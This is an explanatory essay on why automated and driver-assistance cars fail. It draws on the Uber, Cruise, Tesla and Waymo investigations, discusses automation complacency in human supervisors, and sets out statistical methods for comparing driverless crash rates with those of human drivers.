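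Different gaps need different remedies. More data or a better network may help with an object that looks unusual, but developers have to add a missing category themselves, and a car outside its domain should usually not drive itself. Developers know they can't close every gap in advance, so they also provide fallbacks: an automatic stop, a person in the driver's seat or a remote operator. In the best-documented crashes, both the driving software and the fallback failed.

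### Tempe, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system, and an Uber employee sat at the wheel to supervise. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

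Uber's software combined lidar, radar and camera data to label each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". Labelling of this kind is normally the work of trained networks. The steps after it followed rules that engineers had chosen, which the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* sets out:

- A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane had the goal of travelling along that lane.
- An "other" object had no goal, and the software assumed it would stay where it was.
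- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no goal either, although the software could project the person's measured motion forward if the label stayed the same.
- Whenever an object's label changed, the software ignored its earlier positions when predicting its path.

The last rule did the most damage because the system needed at least two positions to work out which way something was moving. Each time it changed Herzberg's label, it treated her as a new object with no known motion.

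| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | 350 feet away, at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | No reaction |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | No reaction |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | No reaction |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary or along the next lane | No reaction |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | No reaction |
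| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | No reaction |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency and withholds braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | No change | No change | Operator takes the wheel, at 39 mph |

Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time, and the software never predicted that she would continue.

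The delay in braking was also deliberate. Uber's software defined an emergency as one requiring deceleration above 7 m/s², or deceleration that built up faster than 5 m/s³. It then suppressed braking for one second, without alerting the operator, so that a false alarm could clear or the operator could step in. If braking within those limits still could not prevent the collision after that second, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually instead of braking hard to reduce the impact.

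A rough calculation shows the effect of these limits. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was moving at 19.3 m/s, about 22 metres from the point of collision. Braking at 7 m/s² from then on would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17. But if deceleration could rise at only 5 m/s³, the car would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s² and would still have hit her at about 35 mph. Uber later raised the limit on that rate to 20 m/s³, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph.

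The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber had set it to switch off whenever the experimental system was on, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path with its system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Those simulations assumed perfect sensors, but a British test centre, Thatcham Research, obtained similar results on a track with a moving dummy and a bicycle. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and left Volvo's braking on.

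The crash only partly meets the test for a specification failure. The wrong labels were a capability failure, since a perfect classifier would have labelled Herzberg a pedestrian from the start, and the software might then have projected her motion across the road. But the software was following its specification when it discarded her motion history, waited one second and did not brake to soften the impact. Uber reported that, in simulation, its September 2018 software would have braked more than four seconds before the original impact. That version had both better recognition and different rules, so the simulation can't separate their effects.

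Uber had good reason to expect pedestrians away from crosswalks, but it relied on its operators to handle them. Its test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, its operators said they routinely met such pedestrians, and its training course prepared them for these encounters.

### The operator in Tempe

The operator had placed her phone at the bottom of the centre console, and it was streaming a television show. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. She last looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

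The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road, and it also criticised Uber's management of the risk. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car had carried a second employee, who made notes on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one operator, which allowed it to run more cars. A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings unless somebody reported a problem. Even so, they had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in less than a year.

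These are failures of management, since the operator had been told to watch the road and keep her hands near the wheel. But the engineering rules depended on the operator following those instructions. Suppressing the brakes for a second is defensible if an alert person is ready to brake, and Uber had made little effort to check whether the operator was alert. When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber put two people in each car and installed a camera that raised an alert if the driver looked away for several seconds.

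### A pull-over in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a woman about 20 feet along a San Francisco street. Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman (2024) combined the two firms' timelines and drew harsher conclusions.

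The woman was crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal as the Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a green light. She crossed the Cruise car's lane first. A learned model predicted that she would clear the lane in time, and the car sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still in its lane. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers approaching someone in a crosswalk to take care and slow down, or otherwise protect the pedestrian.

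Oncoming traffic then stopped the pedestrian in front of the Nissan. The Cruise software predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it checked predicted paths only for conflicts with the Cruise car's path. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph, carried her forward and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. She landed about 21 feet in front of the car, 0.78 seconds before it reached her. By then the software was losing track of her as a pedestrian. It began to brake a quarter of a second before impact because it had detected something in the road, and the car hit her at 18.6 mph.

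Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. It also calculated that a braking command at the moment she landed would have prevented contact. Braking that quickly is a demanding standard, but Koopman notes that fast reactions are supposed to be one of the advantages of a driverless car.

The car's collision software chose a response by rules based on the type of object, the estimated severity and the side of the car that had been hit. Just before impact, the relevant lidar sensors detected only the woman's raised leg, at the edge of the lane, so the software recorded a side collision instead of a frontal one. If it had recorded a frontal collision, the car would have made an emergency stop. For a side collision, the rules required it to stop in the outermost lane, out of the way of traffic.

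The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of the lane in the wrong place. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and started moving again a twentieth of a second later, with the woman underneath. It reached 7.7 mph. Her body held back one of the wheels, and the mismatch in wheel rotation eventually triggered a general fault response that stopped the car. Otherwise, according to Koopman, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

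Exponent found no hardware failure and no code that departed from its design. The car would have stayed still if it had either read the collision correctly or had a correct map, so the dragging was caused by errors of perception and mapping, which are failures to meet the specification. But the rule for what to do after a collision was also faulty. Cruise's software treated any object that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person, and the rule let the car drive away from a side impact with a possible person before any human had looked, although somebody hit from the side can also end up under the wheels.

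In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA, the company described the defect as an attempt to pull over "when a pullover is not the desired post-collision response" and said that a car with the new software would have stayed where it was.

The industry calls the state a car should reach when it cannot continue a "minimal risk condition". Koopman objects that the term overstates how safe this state is, since it means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Any way of stopping involves a choice between dangers. A car that stays put can block an ambulance or be hit from behind. In December 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into Cruise cars that braked too hard or became stranded in traffic. Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded cars may have encouraged Cruise to prefer pulling over. A fallback is therefore as much a part of the specification as a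 rule about red lights, and it runs in the situations that the software is most likely to have misunderstood.

### What Cruise did not tell the regulators

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, including some who were about to brief officials. Cruise did not mention the dragging aloud in meetings that day with the mayor's office, NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles, but it played or tried to play a 45-second video that included it. The investigators found that a poor internet connection had probably interrupted the video in three meetings. According to Fortune (2024), Cruise told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting her.

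Cruise's written reports were worse, because a bad connection can't explain what they left out. The first report to NHTSA, due within a day, omitted the dragging, and so did a second ten days later. Koopman notes that a senior lawyer and the head of communications had approved a draft without it. Journalists saw a video that ended before the dragging began, and Cruise did not correct its press statement after learning the facts. Its managers were preoccupied with early accounts that blamed the Cruise car for the whole accident and didn't mention the Nissan.

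California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Quinn Emanuel attributed the omissions to "poor leadership" and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them. That finding deserves some caution, since Cruise commissioned the work and the investigators did not interview the regulators. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month.

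This was a failure of management, which no change to the car's software would have prevented. It left regulators unable to judge whether the remaining cars were safe, because they did not know what this one had done.

### Why supervision weakens as the machine improves

A human supervisor works as a second layer of protection. If the software makes a dangerous error f times per mile, and the supervisor misses a fraction m of those errors, the rate of uncorrected errors is

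r = f × m.

Suppose a car's software makes one dangerous error every ten miles, and its driver, who has learned not to trust it, misses one error in a thousand. That leaves one uncorrected error every 10,000 miles. Engineers then improve the software until it errs once every 1,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and misses one error in ten. There is still one uncorrected error every 10,000 miles, although the software makes a hundredth as many errors. Because the share of errors a driver misses depends on how often the software errs, a developer who measures only the software's error rate will overestimate the gain in safety.

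Psychologists call this effect automation complacency. In an experiment published in 1993, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues asked people to fly a simulated aircraft by hand while an automatic system monitored the engines for faults. After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than people whose system's reliability varied. People noticed failures very well when monitoring the engines was their only task. That result is encouraging for driving, but the experiment included many failures in a short time, whereas a person supervising a good car may wait months for one. The NTSB's Tempe report cites similar findings from air traffic control, aviation and shipping, and concludes that people are "very poor" at this kind of monitoring.

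Drivers supervising an automated car can fail to prevent a crash even when they are watching the road. Trent Victor and colleagues tested 106 drivers on a track, in research for Volvo Cars published in 2018. The cars drove themselves almost perfectly for half an hour, and then the vehicle in front swerved aside to reveal a stationary car or a bag of rubbish. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes forward and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits. Of 76 drivers, 21 still crashed while looking straight at the obstacle. They seem to have expected the car to deal with it. Drivers may have trusted the car more on a test track than they would in traffic, but the result suggests that a camera tracking where drivers look cannot confirm that they are ready to act.

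### Williston, Mountain View and the parked fire engines

Tesla's Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed, using trained networks to find lanes and vehicles in camera images. In Autopilot's early years, engineers hand-wrote the rules for when to warn an inattentive driver, and the owner's manual warned against using the system on many unsuitable roads, but the software did not prevent it.

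In May 2016, near Williston in Florida, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove under the trailer of a lorry that was turning across a highway, killing the Tesla's driver. The NTSB found that the system was not designed to recognise a lorry crossing its path. Automatic braking systems then mostly responded to the rear ends of vehicles ahead. The highway had junctions, which put it outside the conditions Tesla intended Autopilot for, but the software let the driver use Autopilot there. During 37 minutes on Autopilot, the car detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds.

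The crash is a fairly clear case of specification failure. Autopilot could have met its specification and still hit the trailer, because its task did not include crossing traffic and nothing enforced the stated conditions. The lorry driver had also failed to give way, and the Tesla driver was not paying attention, so the specification was one cause among several.

The Mountain View crash was more a failure of capability than of specification. In March 2018, a Model X on a Californian freeway steered out of its lane into the wedge of road between the main lanes and an exit, sped up and hit a concrete barrier. The driver, who had a game running on his phone, died. Autopilot was supposed to keep the car in its lane and failed to do so. But the specification also had a gap. The NTSB found that the car's collision warning and emergency braking were not designed to detect the kind of barrier it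 hit.

Transport Topics' *NHTSA Investigates Whether Tesla Autopilot Recall Did Enough* describes other crashes, in which Teslas on Autopilot ran into emergency vehicles parked on freeways. One hit a fire engine in Culver City, California, in January 2018. Fire engines are common, but they are rarely parked on a freeway. Many driver-assistance systems of that period gave little weight to radar echoes from stationary objects, because bridges and road signs produce them constantly and a car that braked for each one would be undriveable. Such a crash was a specification failure if a rule of that kind caused it, but a shortfall in capability if the camera software missed the vehicle. The public record seldom shows which was the cause.

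### The recall and what it changed

NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021 and reviewed 956 crashes. According to IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall*, the agency set aside more than half, for reasons such as insufficient data, Autopilot being off or another driver being at fault. In 211 of the remaining crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or an obstacle. NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part, and described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. Without the number of miles driven, these counts can't show whether Autopilot is more dangerous than an unassisted driver, but they are better evidence of how its crashes happen.

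In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million vehicles, nearly all the Teslas in the United States. In its defect report, which NHTSA quotes, Tesla conceded that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update that made alerts more prominent, made the system simpler to switch on, and added checks on the driver when Autopilot was in use away from controlled-access highways or near traffic lights and stop signs. According to Teslarati, drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would also lose the use of Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers.

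Four months later, NHTSA closed the investigation and opened another into whether the recall had worked. Tesla had reported 20 crashes of updated cars. When NHTSA tested cars with the cabin camera covered, it found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). The update may have worked better with the camera uncovered. In a letter to Tesla, NHTSA also objected that the simpler way of switching on Autopilot was off by default in cars already on the road. Owners had to find it in a menu, and could turn it off again, even while driving.

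Tesla has maintained that the driver is responsible. It told the NTSB that limits on where a system may operate do not apply at Level 2, because the driver decides where the system is suitable. It agreed to the recall but said it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis, although NHTSA presented its findings as consistent with Tesla's own defect report. Tesla's argument has some force, since the SAE definitions make the Level 2 driver responsible for supervision. But the experiments suggest that many people can't supervise reliably for long.

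In August 2025, a Florida jury assigned Tesla a third of the blame for a fatal 2019 crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million. The driver, who was using Autopilot, had bent down to look for his phone with his foot on the accelerator, and his car killed a young woman beside the road. Tesla said that the driver was solely at fault and that it would appeal.

For years, Tesla's specification for driver monitoring mainly required a measurable force on the steering wheel. A driver could meet that requirement with one hand on the wheel while looking at a phone. Even a perfect force sensor would not have caught this, because the system was specified to measure force instead of attention to the road. Replacing what matters with something easier to measure is a familiar type of specification failure.

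### Remote assistance and the power cut

Most operators of driverless cars employ people who can help from a distance. At Waymo, the car normally sends a question to a person, who answers it while the car stays in control of the driving. This reduces complacency, because staff respond to specific requests instead of waiting for a rare failure. It depends on the car detecting that it needs help and waiting for the answer. In the San Francisco crash, Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already pulling over.

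Having staff answer requests from cars also depends on the requests arriving at different times. Suppose 1,000 cars each send one request an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds. On average, about eight requests are in progress at once, and 20 staff can handle them with little delay. If 400 of these cars send requests within the same two minutes, the same staff need ten minutes to clear the queue. Planning from the average therefore works only while the cars' difficulties are unrelated.

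On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars had a rule to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they sometimes asked a person to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests for confirmation came in a burst. The answers came slowly, stationary cars added to the congestion, and the company suspended its service.

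The rule that cars should ask for confirmation at dark signals worked at individual junctions but failed when much of the fleet followed it at once. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when it had far fewer cars, and that it would now give its cars information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively. The stoppages meet the test for a specification failure because a car that recognised every dark signal correctly, asked for confirmation as instructed and waited for an answer would still have blocked the road. Staffing was also a management decision, but hiring enough people to answer requests in the worst hour of the year would leave most of them idle the rest of the time.

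The remedy returns some decisions from people to the software, so a person is less likely to catch an error in how it handles dark signals. A larger fleet makes this trade-off harder to avoid, because one power cut can stop more cars when there are more in the city. Waymo plans to more than quadruple its fleet by the end of 2027.

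## Measuring safety with miles, disengagements and simulation

The investigations in Tempe and San Francisco established how two cars failed, but could not show how often such cars fail or whether human drivers fail more often on the same streets. Answering those questions requires counting failures over a known distance, and the worst failures are so rare that a fleet may drive for years before the count gives a reliable rate. Developers and regulators have therefore also counted near-failures, staged dangerous situations on closed tracks, and simulated crashes.

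### How many miles are enough

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far a driverless fleet would have to travel to prove itself. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile. A fleet with that rate has a chance of (1 − F)ⁿ of driving n miles without a death. To claim with confidence C that its rate is no higher than F, the fleet needs a clean record so long that a fleet at F would have had only a 1 − C chance of it:

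(1 − F)ⁿ = 1 − C, so n = ln(1 − C)/ln(1 − F).

With C = 0.95 and F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, n is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. This is the minimum distance because it assumes no deaths. One death would raise it to about 435 million miles.

Showing that a fleet is somewhat better than people takes far longer. Over 275 million miles, human drivers would have about three deaths and a fleet that was 20% safer would have 2.4, a difference that chance easily hides. Kalra and Paddock's test requires the upper confidence limit on the fleet's death rate, λ, to fall below the human rate, H:

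λ + 1.645√(λ/n) < H, so n > λ(1.645/(H − λ))².

A fleet with λ = 0.8H needs about 5 billion miles, over which it would have about 43 deaths and human drivers 54. At that mileage it has only an even chance of passing, because its death count might be higher than expected by chance. An 80% chance of passing requires about 11 billion miles. The required mileage is divided by the square of the gap H − λ, so a fleet that is only 10% safer than human drivers needs 22 billion miles for an even chance of passing.

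Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles can say something useful about them.

The calculation ignores everything about a car except its mileage. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher argues that the realistic question is how much the driving adds to the confidence developers already had. Suppose a car is either ten times safer than people or twice as dangerous. After 100 million miles without a death, someone who was 50% confident that the car was safer would become 89% confident, and someone who began at 90% would reach 99%, so the earlier evidence still matters a great deal.

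### California's disengagement reports

For years the most widely quoted figures came from California, which required companies testing automated cars with a safety driver to report their miles and disengagements annually. A disengagement counted if the technology failed or if the driver had to take over immediately for safety. Companies did not have to report a driver switching to manual control because the shift was over.

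Each company decided which interventions had been necessary for safety. One might replay an intervention in simulation and leave it out if the car would have driven safely without it, while another reported every time the driver braked. The counts were also small. In the reports for 2019, Baidu had six disengagements in 108,300 miles, or one per 18,050, and Waymo had 110 in 1.45 million, or one per 13,219. Baidu's rate was lower, but six events are consistent with any true rate from one per 8,300 miles to one per 49,000.

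Publishing the ratio also gave companies a reason to drive on easier roads. Suppose a company's cars disengage once per 1,000 miles downtown and once per 20,000 in the suburbs. If half its miles are downtown, it reports one disengagement per 1,900 miles. If it cuts the downtown share to a tenth, it reports one per 6,900, though its software is the same and it gets less experience on the harder streets. A company could also improve its figure by telling drivers to intervene later, which is dangerous. Kyle Vogt, a founder of Cruise, argued in 2020 that the figures did not show whether a car was ready for commercial use.

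Disengagements by a safety driver also have no equivalent in a car without a driver. In April 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed requiring companies to report system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking. These events can occur with nobody aboard, though a company could still reduce them by choosing quiet roads. Since 2014 the state has separately required testing companies to report any crash that causes an injury or any property damage (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*).

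### Tracks, simulators and an attentive driver

An intervention is more informative if engineers work out what would have happened without it. They do this in simulation, and the same method serves for dangers that the car has never met:

1. Choose a conflict from a crash report, a recording or an engineer's list, such as a car that turns across the path of oncoming traffic.
2. Rebuild the road and the movements of everyone except the car under test.
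3. Let the driving software control that car in a closed loop.
4. Record whether it crashes, how fast, and how badly somebody would probably be hurt.
5. Repeat with different speeds, distances and timings.

Some conflicts make a crash unavoidable, so a crash in such a test does not by itself count against the software. Waymo therefore compares its software with NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), a model of a driver who is sober and watching the danger. The model's response time varies with how quickly the danger becomes apparent.

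Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second when another pulls out and stops 30 metres ahead. The first car needs 16 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s². An attentive driver who brakes after one second has already travelled 15 metres and hits the other car at about 4 metres per second. Software that brakes after half a second stops with six metres to spare. A driver who looks at a phone for two seconds hits the other car at full speed.

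*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo scores the comparison as one of its release criteria. Each scenario counts for or against the software depending on whether the software does better or worse than the model, both in avoiding the collision and in limiting injury. Waymo adds up the results within groups of similar scenarios. Each group has its own pass mark, which Waymo does not publish. Good results in some scenarios can therefore make up for a bad result in another scenario in the same group.

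Waymo has also tested its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. It reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The first result is less impressive than it sounds, because replacing a speeding or drunk driver usually removes the cause of the crash. In a comparison published in 2022, on a small set of reconstructed conflicts, Waymo's software avoided 75% of the collisions and a model of an attentive driver avoided 62.5%. That model is a harder standard than the average driver. But all these reconstructions were based on human drivers' crashes, so they could not include a crash that only software would cause.

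On a closed track, the car uses its real sensors and brakes, while soft dummies or remotely controlled targets stand in for other road users. Each run takes time to set up, so testers can try far fewer variations than in a simulator. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, combined the two methods to test Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and at the University of Michigan's Mcity track. The system had 6 of the 14 competencies they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The tests also revealed dangerous situations that the testers had not known about. The result is weak evidence about commercial fleets, but it shows that outside testers can identify a very unsafe system without billions of miles of driving.

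Simulators can also estimate how often rare crashes occur. Most ordinary traffic is uneventful, so researchers make dangerous events more frequent in simulation and correct the count afterwards. If a sudden cut-in happens once in 10,000 miles of real traffic and once in ten simulated miles, each simulated crash that results from a cut-in counts as a thousandth of a crash.

The correction works only for events that are in the simulator. A car's true crash rate is

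R = Σₛ P(s)c(s),

where P(s) is the share of miles spent in situation s and c(s) the crash rate there. A situation that nobody included adds nothing to the simulated total, however often it occurs on the road. Suppose the listed situations produce one crash per million miles. If unlisted situations make up a thousandth of all miles and produce a crash every 1,000 miles, the true rate is twice the estimate, and running more simulations will not reveal the difference.

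Cruise's post-collision rule would have passed any test in which the car correctly identified the type of impact. To expose the fault, testers would have had to simulate a collision that the car misclassified, with a person trapped underneath. Waymo tries to estimate what it has missed partly from how often it discovers new kinds of scenario that could cause serious injury. In a simple statistical version of this estimate, if 20 of 10,000 recorded conflicts are each the only one of its kind, the chance that the next conflict will be of a new kind is about 20 in 10,000. The estimate assumes that future traffic resembles past traffic, which is doubtful in a new city.

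### Crashes over driverless miles

Waymo's fleet has now driven far enough to test these predictions for injuries. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the company published peer-reviewed comparisons with human drivers after 7.1 million driverless miles and again after 56.7 million. In the first, Waymo's cars had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. The second broke down the results by type of crash, and the reduction was largest at intersections.

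The newest figures use the same methods and cover 271.3 million miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo's published rates and reductions imply the following counts. The intervals include only chance variation in Waymo's count, not uncertainty in the human rate.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo vehicles | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
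|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected at the human rate. It had 7 injury crashes involving pedestrians, compared with 93 expected, and 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected. The totals include every crash in which a Waymo car made contact, whoever was at fault.

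The human crash rates come from police records and traffic counts for the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because most collisions involve only one vehicle from its fleet. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Comparing the fleet's crashed vehicles per mile with the public's crashes per mile would make an equally safe fleet look twice as dangerous.

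Waymo also gives more weight to the human crash rate in the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It raises the human injury rate to allow for an estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not apply this correction to the other two outcomes.

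The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. Teoh and colleagues collected the crash reports that a federal order requires operators to file, up to the end of 2024, and removed duplicates and incidents that did not qualify. For each of the remaining 736, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, disregarding the cost of the sensors and the company name on the vehicle. Two of the three researchers had to agree, or all three discussed the case. They judged only 22% definitely or possibly reportable.

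Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Their rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. They ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often. They were also hit from behind 40% less often, although the interval for that result just includes no difference. In Austin their crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but that figure is based on two crashes. Their rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher, based on three crashes. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey called the cars safer "on a limited scale".

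Teoh and colleagues could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because other operators, including Cruise and Zoox, release few or no mileage figures and no national rule requires them to. Tesla publishes miles between collisions for its supervised system, but those figures reflect both the software and the human supervising it. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) notes that companies generally compare their systems with average human driving, not with comparable vehicles or drivers. A new car with an attentive owner might do better than that average without any automation.

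Researchers can compare the kinds of crashes even when mileage is missing. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to sort crash reports from all operators into the categories of a national sample of police-reported crashes. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of the national sample. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were struck about eight times as often as they struck another vehicle, and the pattern was similar with Waymo left out. These results indirectly support the rate studies, but a company whose cars crashed ten times as often as Waymo's could have the same mix of crashes.

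### Objections to the comparison

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, texting or half asleep, so a car can beat it and still drive worse than a competent person. Waymo replies that its comparison measures the effect on crashes as they now occur. That is a fair answer for public health, but a passenger choosing between Waymo and a careful taxi driver needs a different benchmark. Waymo says no public data source gives both crashes and miles for taxi and ride-hailing drivers. The nearest substitute is a study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo, which covered 25 million miles and found that Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years.

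The choice of area also affects the comparison. Waymo puts the human injury crash rate in San Francisco at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at IIHS put it at 1.27. The IIHS figure covers the wider urban area and does not correct for unreported crashes or for Waymo's concentration on dense streets. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes there is 90% by its own method and about 76% by the IIHS method. Both reductions are large, but a figure for a single city depends heavily on choices of method that headlines omit.

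Many driverless cars that crash have nobody inside, so fewer people can be injured. Jang found an injury in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes, 44% of those in which the car was occupied and 66% of comparable human crashes. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity. They account for little of the difference in airbag deployments, because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anybody is aboard, and deployments fell by about as much as injury crashes did.

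The evidence also depends on the companies, because Waymo supplies the mileage and operators write the crash reports, which can be incomplete, as Cruise's were. Jang found that the narrative omitted the airbag deployment in 18% of crashes where another field of the same report recorded one. His language model also tended to follow the operator's version of events, and identified only seven of the 26 crashes in which the damage showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. Teoh and colleagues relied on the same narratives, though they took airbag deployments from the recorded fields. Waymo answers that it publishes the data behind its results and that NHTSA can act against false reports. The size of the effect also offers some protection against misreported mileage, because Waymo would have to overstate its mileage more than fivefold to show an 82% reduction where none existed.

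Waymo gives no separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too small. In the IIHS data, human drivers were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's 50 million miles in the study would have produced about one fatal crash. It had none, which would happen by chance a third of the time. Over 271 million miles, the human rate would produce about six. One or none would be good evidence of an improvement, but two would fall just short of statistical significance. A count that ignores fault has to include a January 2025 crash in San Francisco, in which a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Even so, Waymo had three crashes with a serious injury or death, against an expected 58, so its death rate is unlikely to be higher than the human rate unless its crashes are unusually lethal.

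Changes to the software are harder to account for. Many versions drove the 271 million miles, and Waymo's cars can drive 5 million in little more than a week. At the average rate, a new version would have three or four injury crashes over that distance. If it were twice as dangerous, it would have about seven, which would barely change the total of 183. Waymo replies that studies of other safety technology also combine versions, and that it tests each release before deployment. Waymo (2026) reported the same 82% reduction in injury crashes up to March, about 50 million miles earlier. But a cumulative figure changes slowly, so the evidence that the latest software is safe comes mainly from the tests before its release.

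### Fewer crashes and a broken rule

A fleet can have a low crash rate and still repeatedly break the same traffic law, as Waymo's cars did by illegally passing stopped school buses before a recall. Suppose a car meets a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles, illegally passes one in ten, and injures a child in one of every 100,000 illegal passes. Over 271 million miles, the fleet would illegally pass about 2,700 buses and injure an expected 0.03 children. Parents and police would notice these violations even though they would not change the crash statistics.

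Most of a driverless car's safety advantage comes from avoiding common dangers, such as inattention at intersections, which account for most crashes. That advantage doesn't help when the software gets a rule wrong. Human drivers who illegally pass school buses do so for their own reasons, but every car in a fleet with the same fault may repeat the violation until somebody changes the software. If the only requirement for release were fewer crashes, a car could meet it and still break the law, and the violations would be a specification failure.

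Favarò and colleagues therefore list compliance with traffic rules as a separate criterion from the risk of collision. Engineers translate each rule into requirements they can test, then measure the share of encounters in which the car meets them. Kalra and Paddock's formula requires much less testing here. If a car handles about 300 staged school buses without a violation, engineers can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1% of such encounters. That holds only for buses like those in the test, so a tester still has to think of cases such as a bus half hidden by a lorry or stopped on the far side of a wide road.

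## Safety cases for driverless cars

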